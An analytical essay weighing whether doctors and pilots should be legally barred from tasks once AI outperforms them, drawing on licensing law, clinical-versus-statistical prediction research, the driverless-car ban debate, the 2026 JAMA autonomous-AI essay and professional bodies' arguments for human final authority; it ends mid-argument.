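# Should doctors and pilots be barred from practice once AI outperforms them? The ethics of human oversight of automated decisions

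## What the question asks: tasks, licences and kinds of oversight

In August 2026 JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association (AMA), published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. The essay argues that in the cognitive parts of medicine, AI alone will soon give better care than doctors do, whether or not the doctors use AI. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, disagreed in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, saying that physicians "have to be in the loop."

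That exchange was about the quality of care. The legal question behind it is whether doctors and pilots should still be allowed to practise once a machine does their work more safely. To bar people here means to forbid them by law to perform a task or practise a profession, which is different from saying they have a moral duty to stop. Someone can think that a doctor who ignores a better machine does wrong and still oppose a law against it, just as most people think it wrong to break a promise to a friend but would not want the police involved.

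### What a licence permits, and why it exists

Medicine and airline flying make good test cases because governments already decide who may do them. In the United States, states issue medical licences. Each state has a Medical Practice Act, which defines the practice of medicine and gives a medical board the power to license doctors, investigate complaints and revoke licences. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States* describes practising medicine as a privilege granted by the people of a state, not an inherent right. That privilege is very broad. A psychiatrist and a heart surgeon hold the same general licence, and neither strictly needs a specialist certificate to get it. Hospitals are largely responsible for keeping the psychiatrist out of the operating theatre, because they grant each doctor privileges for specific treatments, as PracticeLink's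 *You've got the degree and the training. How about the license?* explains.

An airline pilot's licence covers less than a doctor's and goes out of date sooner. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the American version, the airline transport pilot certificate. Under eCFR's *§ 61.153 Eligibility requirements*, part of the online text of US federal regulations, applicants must be at least 23 (21 by one route), be of good moral character, have flying experience, and pass a knowledge test and a practical test. The captain of an airliner also needs a type rating for that aircraft (FAA, 2013), so being qualified to command a Boeing 737 does not qualify someone to command an Airbus A320. The European Union's rule, EASA's *FCL.505.A ATPL(A)*, requires applicants to take their test as commander of an aeroplane with more than one pilot, flying on instruments.

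The Code of Federal Regulations' *14 C.F.R. § 121.441 Proficiency checks* requires a licensed US airline captain to have passed a proficiency check in the past twelve months and, in the past six, either a check or an approved simulator course. eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* also requires flying within the past 90 days. Medical boards are less strict. In most states, a doctor who renews a licence documents some continuing education, and no examiner sits in on a consultation. So aviation already measures how pilots perform particular tasks twice a year, and medicine would have to build a similar routine before anybody could say which doctors a machine outperforms.

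The standard reason for restricting who may practise medicine, given in *Overview of State Medical Boards*, is that an incompetent or impaired physician could harm the public. The US Supreme Court accepted that reason in 1889, in a case recounted in FSMB's *Understanding Medical Regulation in the United States*. Frank Dent had practised medicine in West Virginia for years before the state passed a licensing law. In 1882 a local court convicted him of practising illegally because he had no degree from a "reputable" medical school. The Supreme Court sided with the state, holding that Dent had a right to follow a lawful profession but that the state could attach reasonable conditions to it, above all in a field that demands so much skill and learning. The justices also observed that almost anyone may need a doctor but few people can judge a doctor's learning, so the public has to rely on the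 licence.

The same goes for flying, where passengers cannot assess the captain. Flying also endangers people living under the flight path, who never agreed to the flight. This is third-party risk, the danger an activity imposes on people who have not consented to it. Most medical errors, by contrast, affect a patient who at least agreed to see the doctor.

Those who would bar doctors and pilots apply this rationale to licence holders. West Virginia could end the career of a man already practising medicine because patients could not tell that he was underqualified. By the same reasoning, a state could presumably bar a well-qualified doctor whose diagnoses are measurably worse than a machine's, since patients cannot see that difference either.

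The argument is missing a step, though. A licence sets only a minimum; the FSMB's training text calls regulations "a minimum standard". Doctors who are worse than the median practise lawfully, even when a better one has an office across the street. A doctor who meets today's standard would fall below it because the machine is better only if the standard should rise to the level of the best care available. That is more plausible if the machine is cheap and available everywhere, so that nobody has to settle for worse care. It is much less plausible where the machine is scarce and the alternative to a mediocre doctor is no care.

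### From advice to prohibition

A profession consists of many tasks. A doctor takes histories, diagnoses, prescribes, operates and counsels. A pilot flies the aircraft, monitors its systems, decides where to go in bad weather, and commands the crew. Emanuel and colleagues make their claim for five tasks: drawing out the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They do not include surgery or childbirth. The American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) also concedes that individual tasks will change, but defines the profession by lasting responsibilities such as clinical judgment and human connection. Both sides could therefore agree to hand over much of the testing and measuring. They disagree about choosing a diagnosis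 and a treatment, which Emanuel and colleagues count as a cognitive task and the Association counts as judgment.

Aviation law already separates command from the crew's other tasks. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives an airline captain full authority over the other crew members, whether or not the captain holds the certificates to do their jobs. A captain therefore does not have to be the best person aboard at a job to command those who do it. On that principle, a machine that flies better than the captain would not automatically take over the captain's authority.

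"Barred from practice" can therefore mean several things, and most of the possible rules stop well short of abolishing a profession. The table lists them from weakest to strongest. The examples are illustrative, though two of the aviation ones closely resemble rules now in force.

| Restriction | In medicine | In aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to consult the machine | A radiologist must look at the AI's reading of a mammogram before signing the report | A crew must read the machine's suggested diversion airport before choosing one |
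| Duty to defer to it | A doctor must prescribe the insulin dose the machine calculates, even if she would choose another | A crew must follow the collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb or descend |
| Liability for overriding it | A doctor may dismiss the machine's cancer warning, but owes damages if the patient has cancer | A captain may switch off the automatic landing system, but the airline owes damages if the manual landing goes wrong |
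| Ban on doing one task unaided | No pathologist may grade a biopsy without the machine | No crew may land in dense fog without automatic landing or equivalent guidance |
| Ban on the profession | Nobody may practise medicine | No airline may put a human pilot in the cockpit |

The order of the middle rows is debatable, because a duty to defer is weaker than the threat of a lawsuit if no one enforces it, but stronger if breaching it means losing a licence.

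Deference means following the machine's judgement even when one's own differs, and it needs stronger evidence to justify it than consultation does. Suppose a doctor and a machine each sort 1,000 patients into ill and healthy. The doctor is right about 900 and the machine about 940. They disagree on 100 patients, and the machine is right about 70 of those. A doctor who always deferred would get 940 right. A doctor who overruled the machine only on the 30 patients where it was wrong and the doctor was right would get 970. One who settled disagreements by coin toss would get about 920, fewer than the machine alone. The case for a duty to defer therefore depends on how well doctors can tell when the machine is wrong, as well as on its average accuracy.

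Existing aviation rules do not require pilots to defer completely to automation. Pilots must obey a collision-avoidance instruction at once, even if an air traffic controller says otherwise, unless obeying would itself endanger the aircraft. eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the captain the "final authority" on operating the aircraft and lets a captain break the general flight rules as far as an emergency requires. A legislature that wanted a strict duty to defer would have to amend that section.

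The rules on two small helicopters offer a precedent for restricting a single task without withdrawing a licence. Under eCFR's *Part 61—Certification*, a person who holds a helicopter rating may not handle the controls of a Robinson R-22 or R-44 in flight without extra ground training on hazards such as rotor stall. To act as pilot in command, that person needs either 200 hours in helicopters, with at least 50 in the model concerned, or ten hours of special flight training and an instructor's endorsement. Pilots can meet these requirements through training, but a doctor barred from diagnosing because a machine does it better could regain that right only if training made her better than the machine.

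A ban on unaided work lets the pathologist grade the biopsy only if the machine takes part. It in effect requires hybrid care, in which a clinician and an AI system both contribute to the decision. Emanuel and colleagues expect hybrid care to be worse than the machine alone. If they are right, such a ban would entrench the worse arrangement, whereas the law that follows from their view would exclude people from the decision altogether.

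### In the loop, on the loop, autonomous

Restrictions apply to people. A separate set of terms describes how much a person has to do with each of the machine's decisions.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. For example, an AI system drafts a prescription, and a doctor must sign it before it goes to the pharmacy. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. An autopilot in cruise corrects the heading hundreds of times without the pilots' approval, but they can take over if something looks wrong. An autonomous AI's decisions take effect without a person approving or monitoring each one.

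UpDoc, a system that gives insulin dosing instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes, comes close to the last of these. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it in 2025. The physician Rajiva Gupta writes in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that clinicians set the targets and limits in advance, and that within them the system instructs patients, withholds advice or directs them to seek help. Gupta presents this as limited autonomy, which seems a fair label because clinicians fix the range of doses before the system gives any instructions.

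These terms fit tasks better than whole jobs. On one flight, the crew may be on the loop for steering and in the loop for a diversion, which the computer proposes and the captain accepts. When Whyte says that physicians have to be in the loop, he plainly means more than the strict definition requires, since a doctor could meet it by signing every prescription after looking at each for two seconds.

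According to epocrates, a clinical reference service, Emanuel and colleagues describe a system in which regulation and liability assume a supervising human, and insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician. A rule that a person must approve every decision bars machines from deciding alone. The proposal to bar people would reverse this existing restriction.

### What it takes to outperform

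All of this depends on the claim that the machine is better, which is incomplete unless we specify whom it outperforms, on which task and cases, and by what measure. In an invented example, 1,000 people come for screening, and 100 of them have the disease. The last column shows what happens when the same doctors and machine, with unchanged error rates, move to a specialist clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients are ill.

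| | Missed illness (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Correct overall, screening | Correct overall, clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General doctor | 20 | 90 | 89.0% | 85% |
| Machine | 40 | 18 | 94.2% | 79% |
| Specialist | 10 | 18 | 97.2% | 94% |
| Calling everyone healthy | 100 | 0 | 90.0% | 50% |

In screening, the machine is more accurate overall than the general doctor, but it misses twice as many sick people. Its accuracy is higher because it raises fewer false alarms among the healthy, who are the great majority. For the same reason, declaring everyone healthy without examining anyone would also be more accurate than the general doctor. In the clinic, where illness is common, the general doctor is more accurate than the machine, although neither has changed. The specialist outperforms the machine in both settings, which matters a great deal in a city hospital but makes no difference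 in a district that has no specialist. A law that barred all doctors from this diagnosis because of the 94.2% figure would be wrong for some doctors and in some settings, and it would leave more illness undetected.

Published comparisons depend on these same factors. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes several that Emanuel and colleagues cite. In 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians had to work from memory, without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which few doctors do when a case is hard. In another study, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, against 15.9% for 20 internists, who saw only 302 of them. The missing 75 cases are unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the model and the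 internists did not take the same test. The editorial *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) acknowledges that such studies leave out much of the breadth and depth of practice, and compares them to licensing examinations, which isolate reasoning in a similar way. The comparison is apt, but a new doctor who passes the examination still works under supervision for years before practising alone.

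The choice of measure can matter even when the cases are real patients. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji urges caution about the JAMA essay. He cites health researcher Avedis Donabedian's traditional scheme for judging the quality of care, which separates structure (staff and equipment), process (what clinicians do) and outcome (what happens to the patient). A correct diagnosis belongs to process. In a 2026 Kenyan trial that Gupta mentions, AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce the rate of treatment failure.

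## The argument that people should stop doing what machines do more safely

Psychologists compared professionals with mechanical rules decades before AI could diagnose patients. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas used the same information to predict such things as whether a prisoner would stay out of jail on parole. The clinicians did not do better than the formulas in any of the studies.

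In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, somebody thinks the facts over informally and perhaps discusses them with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or other fixed procedure combines them, so the same facts always give the same answer. To take an invented example, a parole psychologist reads a prisoner's file and forms an impression, whereas a formula adds two points for each earlier conviction, subtracts three for a steady job, and predicts a return to prison above a certain total. Most of the formulas in this research were linear, meaning they did little more than add up weighted facts.

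In 1966 Sawyer reviewed studies in which clinicians had extra information, such as interviews, that the formula lacked, and found no evidence that they predicted better. His review addresses the objection that a test on identical files deprives clinicians of what they learn from talking to people. Dawes, Faust and Meehl in 1989, and Grove and Meehl in 1996, reviewed more than a hundred comparisons with much the same result. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's later tally that no more than 5% of 136 studies found the clinician's informal method more accurate.

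The margin was usually modest. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. The two methods were often about equally accurate, and human judgment was rarely more accurate.

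The philosophers Bishop and Trout write that experts making high-stakes judgments would sometimes do better to hand their caseload to a formula that a smart eight-year-old could work out, and then follow the result. When experts trust their own impressions over a more accurate formula, their extra mistakes harm other people. A parole board that does this will keep more harmless people in prison or release more dangerous ones.

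This argument supports deferring to the formula only on forecasts. Someone still has to decide what is worth forecasting, collect the facts and act on the answer, and Bishop and Trout concede that discovering a good formula takes expertise. The board members could follow the formula and keep their jobs. A law that removed them would need a further reason to think their taking part wrongs someone, and people debating driverless cars offered one.

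### Drunk robots

In 2015 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that the law might one day forbid people to drive. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Should we expect a ban on human drivers?* (2015) gives his reasons: a car is a "two-ton death machine", and computers will be able to drive it better than people. Two years later a pair of philosophers at Monash University in Australia gave the idea a proper argument. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, reason roughly as follows:

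1. Cars that rely on a human supervisor are dangerous in ordinary hands, so the machines worth discussing are those that need no supervision.
2. As long as such cars are less safe than human drivers, selling them is wrong.
3. People arguably have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who have not agreed to it.
4. Once driverless cars endanger third parties less than human drivers do, anyone who takes the wheel exposes other people to an extra risk.
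5. Imposing that extra risk is wrong, as drunk driving is wrong, and the law should forbid it.

The first step rules out a compromise in which the car drives itself and its owner keeps watch. Sparrow and Howard expect the owner of a car that is 99.9% reliable to soon stop watching. An owner who then has to intervene takes at least two seconds, and perhaps more than 30, to understand what is happening on the road, which is too long if a child has run out from behind a parked car. They accept that trained professionals such as airline pilots can resist this loss of attention to some extent. For everyone else they favour cars that require nothing from the people inside, which was the approach Google's project, now Waymo, was taking when they wrote.

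In the third step, Sparrow and Howard make a limited claim, that the public resents risks it doesn't think necessary for the benefits of motoring. Their evidence is the strong support for drunk-driving laws and the growing support for laws on passive smoking. They would like to say that nobody has any right to endanger others, but they admit that ordinary life refutes this, since every driver puts other people at risk and governments tolerate deaths that a lower speed limit would prevent.

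Speed limiters are awkward for this claim. A device that stopped cars from speeding would save many lives, yet the public has never demanded one. Sparrow and Howard reply that a limiter takes something away from drivers, but a self-driving car frees them from a chore, so people will have less sympathy for those who refuse it. This is a plausible prediction about voters but a weaker moral argument, because a speeding car does the same harm to a pedestrian whether or not its driver dislikes limiters. Anyone who accepts steps three to five should probably want limiters too.

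Judging whether driverless cars have passed the threshold in step four requires crash records that compare the harm they and human drivers cause to third parties, on the same roads and in the same weather. A fall in injuries to a car's own occupants wouldn't meet the test. Roads and weather have to match because a fleet that avoids snow and country lanes should crash less than drivers who can't avoid them.

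### How a ban could come about

Sparrow and Howard describe two ways in which courts could push legislatures towards a ban. In the first, a person switches off a good autonomous system, drives the car by hand and badly injures someone. The victim sues, arguing that taking the wheel was negligent. Sparrow and Howard think the victim will probably win if the system was much less likely to crash, either in general or in that situation. Anyone who drives such a car by hand would then run the same legal risk.

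In the second, the victim sues the manufacturer for selling a car that a human can drive. American courts judge some product designs by a risk-utility test, which weighs a design's danger against its usefulness. Once software drives better than people, the manufacturer can foresee that including a steering wheel will lead to injuries. It could ask buyers to waive their right to sue, but an injured pedestrian would not have signed that waiver.

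Costs may lead most people to give up driving before the law requires it. Sparrow and Howard expect driverless cars to be cheaper to insure, and cheaper to build once the manual controls are removed. Hire companies would then prefer cars without steering wheels, and manual driving could become an expensive hobby.

They think governments are more likely to require new cars to have no manual option, or to forbid people to drive by hand a car that can drive itself, than to ban human driving overnight. Cars were on average 9.8 years old in the European Union and 11.4 in the United States when they wrote, so human drivers would still fill the roads for years after better machines went on sale. They regret this delay, partly because human drivers make the roads harder for the machines. For example, people may learn to cut in front of a driverless car because they know it will always brake.

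Monash University's *Safety assurance system for automated vehicles*, a submission to Australia's National Transport Commission, repeats the argument. A ban might also be unconstitutional in some countries. CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (2020) reports a former judge's view that this may be true in Germany, but warns readers not to take it as solid information on German law.

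### Safer than which driver?

A small share of drivers, many of them young or reckless, cause most road deaths. A machine can therefore be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers. Suppose that in a group of 100 drivers, ten reckless ones cause an average of six crashes each over some period, and the other 90 cause an average of 0.4 each. The average for the whole group is 0.96. A machine that causes 0.7 crashes per car over the same period is safer than that average but more dangerous than the 90 safer drivers.

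Sparrow and Howard see a familiar split in moral philosophy over when to bring in the machines. Someone who judges policies by their total consequences would do it at once, because crashes fall from 96 to 70. Someone who thinks each person has a claim not to suffer for other people's benefit might wait until the machine beats most drivers, or even the best one. They argue that the gap between these thresholds will close quickly, since a machine that outdrives the average person needs only a bit more progress to outdrive everyone. They add that governments should reason about totals anyway when deciding on public health.

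But in this example a different law would prevent more crashes. If only the ten reckless drivers have to use the machine, crashes fall to 43, compared with 70 if everyone has to use it. A general ban is better only if nobody can identify the bad drivers in advance, or once the machine is also safer than the good ones. It is hard to identify bad drivers among motorists. But airlines test their pilots every few months, and a medical board could in principle test doctors against a machine, so a selective rule is a realistic option for these professions.

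### The comparison with drunk driving

In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey try to give the drunk-driving comparison better support. They agree with Sparrow and Howard's conclusion but complain that Sparrow and Howard barely argue for it. Bhargava and Berkey's own argument applies only if driverless cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, serve people's purposes as well, and put others at less risk.

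This argument rests on the principle that if two ways of reaching a goal are equally available and about equally effective, but one puts other people at significantly higher risk of death and injury, people must take the safer one, even if it is modestly more burdensome for them. Bhargava and Berkey say that this principle best explains why drunk driving is wrong. A drunk driver could have waited or found a sober friend to drive, and nobody thinks the inconvenience excuses the danger. Riding in a driverless car is even less of an inconvenience, since people leave when they like and arrive at the same place. They lose the pleasure of driving, but Bhargava and Berkey consider that a modest loss and would let people enjoy driving on private roads and race tracks.

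The argument depends on what "significantly" means. Bhargava and Berkey suggest that an increase of even 5% or 10% counts when it affects a large population. If a trip has a one in 100 million chance of killing somebody else, driving by hand at a 5% higher risk causes one extra death in two billion trips. It would be odd to treat a careful driver on one such trip like a drunk driver. But in a country whose people make 500 million trips a day, the same 5% causes an extra death every four days, which a government can hardly ignore. The argument therefore seems to justify a public rule better than it justifies blaming individual drivers.

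Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that people accept risks as large as those of traffic only if they get something in return, not because the risks are negligible. At present, pedestrians benefit from living in a society where everybody can travel. If driverless cars can provide that more safely, pedestrians gain nothing from a stranger's enjoyment of driving. Müller and Gogoll would ban manual cars from regular traffic and then look for an arrangement that car lovers can accept.

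Dakota Digital Academy's *A duty to use autonomous vehicles* objects that a duty to use such cars is an extraordinary claim, and that showing their use is permissible doesn't prove it. The objection is right about the burden of proof, but it doesn't refute Bhargava and Berkey's argument, which starts from what drivers owe to other people and doesn't infer a duty from permissibility.

Although Bhargava and Berkey liken driving to drunk driving, they reject an immediate ban because many people couldn't afford to replace their cars and still need to get to work. They would instead ban the production and sale of new manual cars for public roads, on grounds similar to those for compulsory vaccination. Before driverless cars become as cheap as ordinary ones, governments could use tax credits, a special tax on manual cars, or a scheme to buy old ones back. Under this proposal, people would still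 be driving for years.

### The medical version

Sparrow later applied similar thinking to hospitals with Joshua Hatherley, also a philosopher. In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2019), they argue that whenever a machine produces better outcomes for patients than people doing the same task, people will be obliged to defer to it. They also expect hospitals to have a duty to buy the best system available, because a hospital that knowingly uses a worse one harms its patients.

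This argument applies even when no third party is at risk. A driver owes strangers some care, but a doctor has agreed to help a particular patient and fails that patient by choosing a worse method. The duty depends on outcomes, however, so better diagnosis alone isn't enough to establish it. The Kenyan trial, in which AI improved diagnoses without significantly reducing treatment failure, would not by itself establish the duty.

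Sparrow and Hatherley are uneasy about the implications of their own argument. If every hospital must buy the best system, they may all buy the same one. A bad doctor might harm dozens of patients, whereas a fault in a system that reads everybody's chest X-rays could affect hundreds of thousands. Doctors who no longer read X-rays themselves would also be less likely to notice the fault. Keeping a second system in reserve would help, but fitting each system into a hospital's records and routines is expensive, and that money could otherwise be spent on treating patients. The best system for an individual patient may therefore not be the best one for a whole country to rely on.

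Sparrow and Hatherley also set a limit on what doctors should hand over. Whether to switch off a father's ventilator, or how much dignity to give up for a longer life, depends on what somebody values. They don't think machines will be able to reason about such questions for the foreseeable future. Doctors can therefore have a duty to defer to AI on a treatment's likely effect while people still decide whether to have it.

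### The essay in JAMA

A doctor who defers to a machine can still step in when it seems wrong. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and the two Khoslas argue that this freedom does damage. In cognitive tasks, they expect AI alone to provide better care than doctors with AI. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* opens with the opposing view of Wachter, who wrote a book on AI in healthcare and expects doctors with AI to provide the highest tier of care and AI alone to be medicine's "economy class".

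The argument has two premises. The first is that AI alone already equals or beats doctors at the five tasks its proponents list, and that the gap will probably grow. The second is that once a machine is consistently better than a person, adding the person makes the results worse. Proponents support the second premise with pooled studies of human-AI teams and with the history of chess, where, according to Medical Economics, computers playing alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and computers by 2017.

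In an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel argues that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one. In 1,000 cases, such an AI makes about one error. If a doctor wrongly overrules just 1% of its correct answers, the doctor adds about ten errors and can remove at most one. The result could change if doctors overruled the AI only when they had a particular reason, such as an allergy missing from the patient's record. It would then depend on how often they were wrong when they stepped in, which hospitals can measure.

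The paper forecasts that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for real cognitive tasks in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". It doesn't call for barring doctors from practice, or even from the five tasks. Axios reports that the paper calls on policymakers and the profession to work out urgently how to organise, regulate and pay for such care, who is liable for it, and how to train doctors. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will still need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers offline. He also wants medical schools to put more weight on empathy.

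The authors list substantial caveats. Most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and they say that rules on liability, regulation and payment make it hard to test AI working alone on real patients. A few recent studies still found doctors equal or superior, for example at diagnosing paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. Models still perform unpredictably when researchers deliberately try to make them fail. Current robots can't replace human hands in surgery and childbirth. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the authors make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

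Emanuel also told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients, only that the figure is high. This gap affects both sides of the argument, because without an exact figure a hospital can't say what a machine would have to beat. The cardiologist Eric Topol, also quoted by Southwick, concludes that the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven" because the studies were not of real-world medicine. That seems fair for care as a whole, and the authors nearly concede it when they ask for more trials on real patients.

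Two of the four authors stand to gain if they are right. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and says its founding mission was to prove that AI could outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. If insurers began paying for care without a clinician, companies like these would be among the first to benefit. That is a good reason to want people with no stake to run the decisive trials, though it doesn't make the studies wrong. The American Medical Association also has a stake, since it represents doctors.

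### From drivers to doctors and pilots

The drunk-robots argument is strong because human drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. But a patient who chooses a human doctor, knowing that the machine makes fewer mistakes, mainly risks his own health, and Sparrow and Howard accept that people have a right to do that. Dakota Digital Academy's *When Safer Than Average Human Drivers* lists informed consent and voluntary acceptance first among five factors that help make a risk acceptable, ahead of the balance of benefits, the availability of safer alternatives and the fairness of the distribution.

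Consent protects less than it may seem to, though. Patients have to know how the doctor's accuracy compares with the machine's, and few can judge a doctor's accuracy for themselves. If a doctor ignores a better machine without telling the patient, the patient hasn't consented to the extra risk. Unconscious patients can't choose, and parents choose for babies. Some mistakes also endanger other people. If a doctor misses a case of tuberculosis, for example, the patient may infect his family. In these cases the argument from third-party risk, or something close to it, does apply to medicine. It doesn't apply to an informed adult with a bad knee, who is owed an honest account of the two error rates.

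Pilots are much closer to drivers than doctors are. Passengers agree to fly, but those on the same flight can't each choose between a human pilot and a computer. People on the ground haven't agreed to any of the risk. Sparrow and Howard say in a note that their conclusions extend to "other passenger vehicles" once driverless versions are safer, and that category includes airliners. If pilotless aircraft proved safer, and airlines could get them at similar cost, the case for a legal ban would be stronger for pilots than for doctors.

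The premises in this debate support quite different restrictions, and each needs something more before it supports even that.

| Premise | Restriction it supports | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A formula predicts at least as well as an expert | Duty to consult it | For a duty to defer, evidence that experts can't tell when it is wrong |
| Patients do better when the machine decides | Duty to defer, and perhaps liability for overriding | Outcomes in real patients, for that task |
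| Human correction makes the machine's results worse | Keeping people out of that decision | Evidence that training doctors to intervene less often would not solve the problem |
| Human practice puts people at avoidable risk without their consent | Ban on people doing the task | A safer machine that is available and affordable |

None of these premises justifies banning a whole profession. That would require a machine that was better at all of the profession's tasks, including the ones that Emanuel and his co-authors leave to people. Even the fourth premise, the only one that leads directly to a legal prohibition, applies to one task at a time. A state could bar captains from landing by hand and still want them on board to handle a medical emergency or a fight in the cabin.

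All four premises also depend on measuring harm correctly, which takes more than counting errors. Suppose that in 10,000 cases people make 800 errors and a machine makes 500. If each human error does one unit of harm and each machine error does two, people cause 800 units of harm and the machine causes 1,000. The machine is safer only if its average error does less than 1.6 times as much harm as a human one.

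Machine errors could easily be worse on average. A system might do well on common complaints but fail on rare, dangerous ones, or repeat the same mistake in thousands of patients before anyone notices, as Sparrow and Hatherley fear. Machine errors could also be milder, if people's worst mistakes come from exhaustion or drink. The machine would then reduce harm by more than the drop from 800 errors to 500 suggests. In this example, a legislature that barred people from the task on the error count alone would raise total harm by a quarter.

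## The argument that a responsible professional must have the final say

Besides citing error rates, the organisations that represent doctors and pilots argue that a person must answer for any decision that may kill somebody, and that this person must therefore be able to overrule the machine. If they are right, most serious decisions should stay with people however accurate machines become.

### What doctors and pilots claim

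In a framework it published with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026, the American Medical Association treats accountability as part of clinical judgment, one of five lasting responsibilities it assigns to doctors. The Association writes that patients will continue to rely on physicians for the "synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" supply. It wants physicians to help decide which tasks machines take over and where human oversight remains essential.

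*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprints the Association's standing policy, which is more exact. Under this policy, with few exceptions, a "qualified human" should be in the loop for medical decisions and able to override the AI. Only a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI counts as qualified. In June 2026 the AMA's delegates added that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. They applied this to insurers too, saying that software should not replace a physician's review when an insurer decides whether to pay for treatment.

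The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, published an ethics paper at the end of August. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), the ACP argues that AI cannot be accountable to patients, appreciate a patient's values over time or form a therapeutic alliance. The ACP would allow autonomous AI only rarely, for simple, low-risk decisions, and only if a clinician can always step in, according to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026).

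Robert Wachter, who runs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, is more flexible still. He is the "economy class" author whom Emanuel and his colleagues set out to refute. In *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), a Tradeoffs interview about his book *A Giant Leap*, he compares basic AI care to coach class on an airliner, which he describes as safe, generally effective, perhaps convenient, and not very personal. People who could afford a human doctor would pay for one, with "maybe no greater clinical outcomes." The higher tier of care he describes may therefore be better only in the attention that patients receive.

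Wachter wants doctors to handle complex and emotionally difficult problems, but he doubts that a human must always take part in simpler ones. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on a Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he asks why a patient should have to see a doctor for a prescription if AI can correctly diagnose a urinary tract infection. He cites an estimate that a primary care doctor would need 27 hours a day just to provide the recommended preventive care. He thinks that insisting on a doctor for everything may make primary care impossible to fix.

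Pilots' unions are much stricter. In their joint paper *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), the European and international pilots' associations say they want humans to keep full control and accountability in all operations. De Vos (2026) reports in *AI Must Support, Not Replace* that they want AI to offer pilots options rather than directives, and pilots to be able to override it at any time. Current aviation rules don't fully meet that demand, because pilots must obey the collision-avoidance system. Another pilots' union, ALPA, wants at least two qualified and rested pilots on the flight deck at all times, as Francis (2025) explains in *RCO Update*.

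The College and the pilots' unions, like the AMA, would lose members and influence if machines replaced the people they represent. ALPA's *Multiplying Engagement* (2026) discusses plans for single-pilot flying under the heading "Threat to the Profession". In May 2026, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society held a workshop to prepare their framework. The first objective on the agenda (Digital Medicine Society, 2026) was to articulate physicians' "non-delegable responsibilities", and the organisers took for granted that such responsibilities exist. In a survey described in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians said that physicians should keep final authority over AI's recommendations. That figure could reflect experience or self-interest, but the argument needs an answer in either case.

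### From blame to control

Suppose a patient dies after receiving ten times the right dose of a drug. If a doctor chose the dose, the family can ask her why. A court can order her to pay damages, and the medical board can take away her licence. She will probably feel terrible, and colleagues who hear about the case will check their decimal points. If a machine chose the dose, it may generate an explanation on request, but blaming it achieves nothing, because it feels no guilt and has no career to lose.

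The argument for giving professionals the final say depends on a link between blame and control. It is unfair to blame people for something they couldn't influence, so whoever answers for a decision must have had the power to make it differently. The pilots' associations say that accountability and authority must align. A captain who answers for the safety of a flight therefore needs the last word on how to fly it.

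That seems right, but the principle doesn't specify who should have accountability and authority. It would allow a pilot to have neither, as long as somebody else had both.

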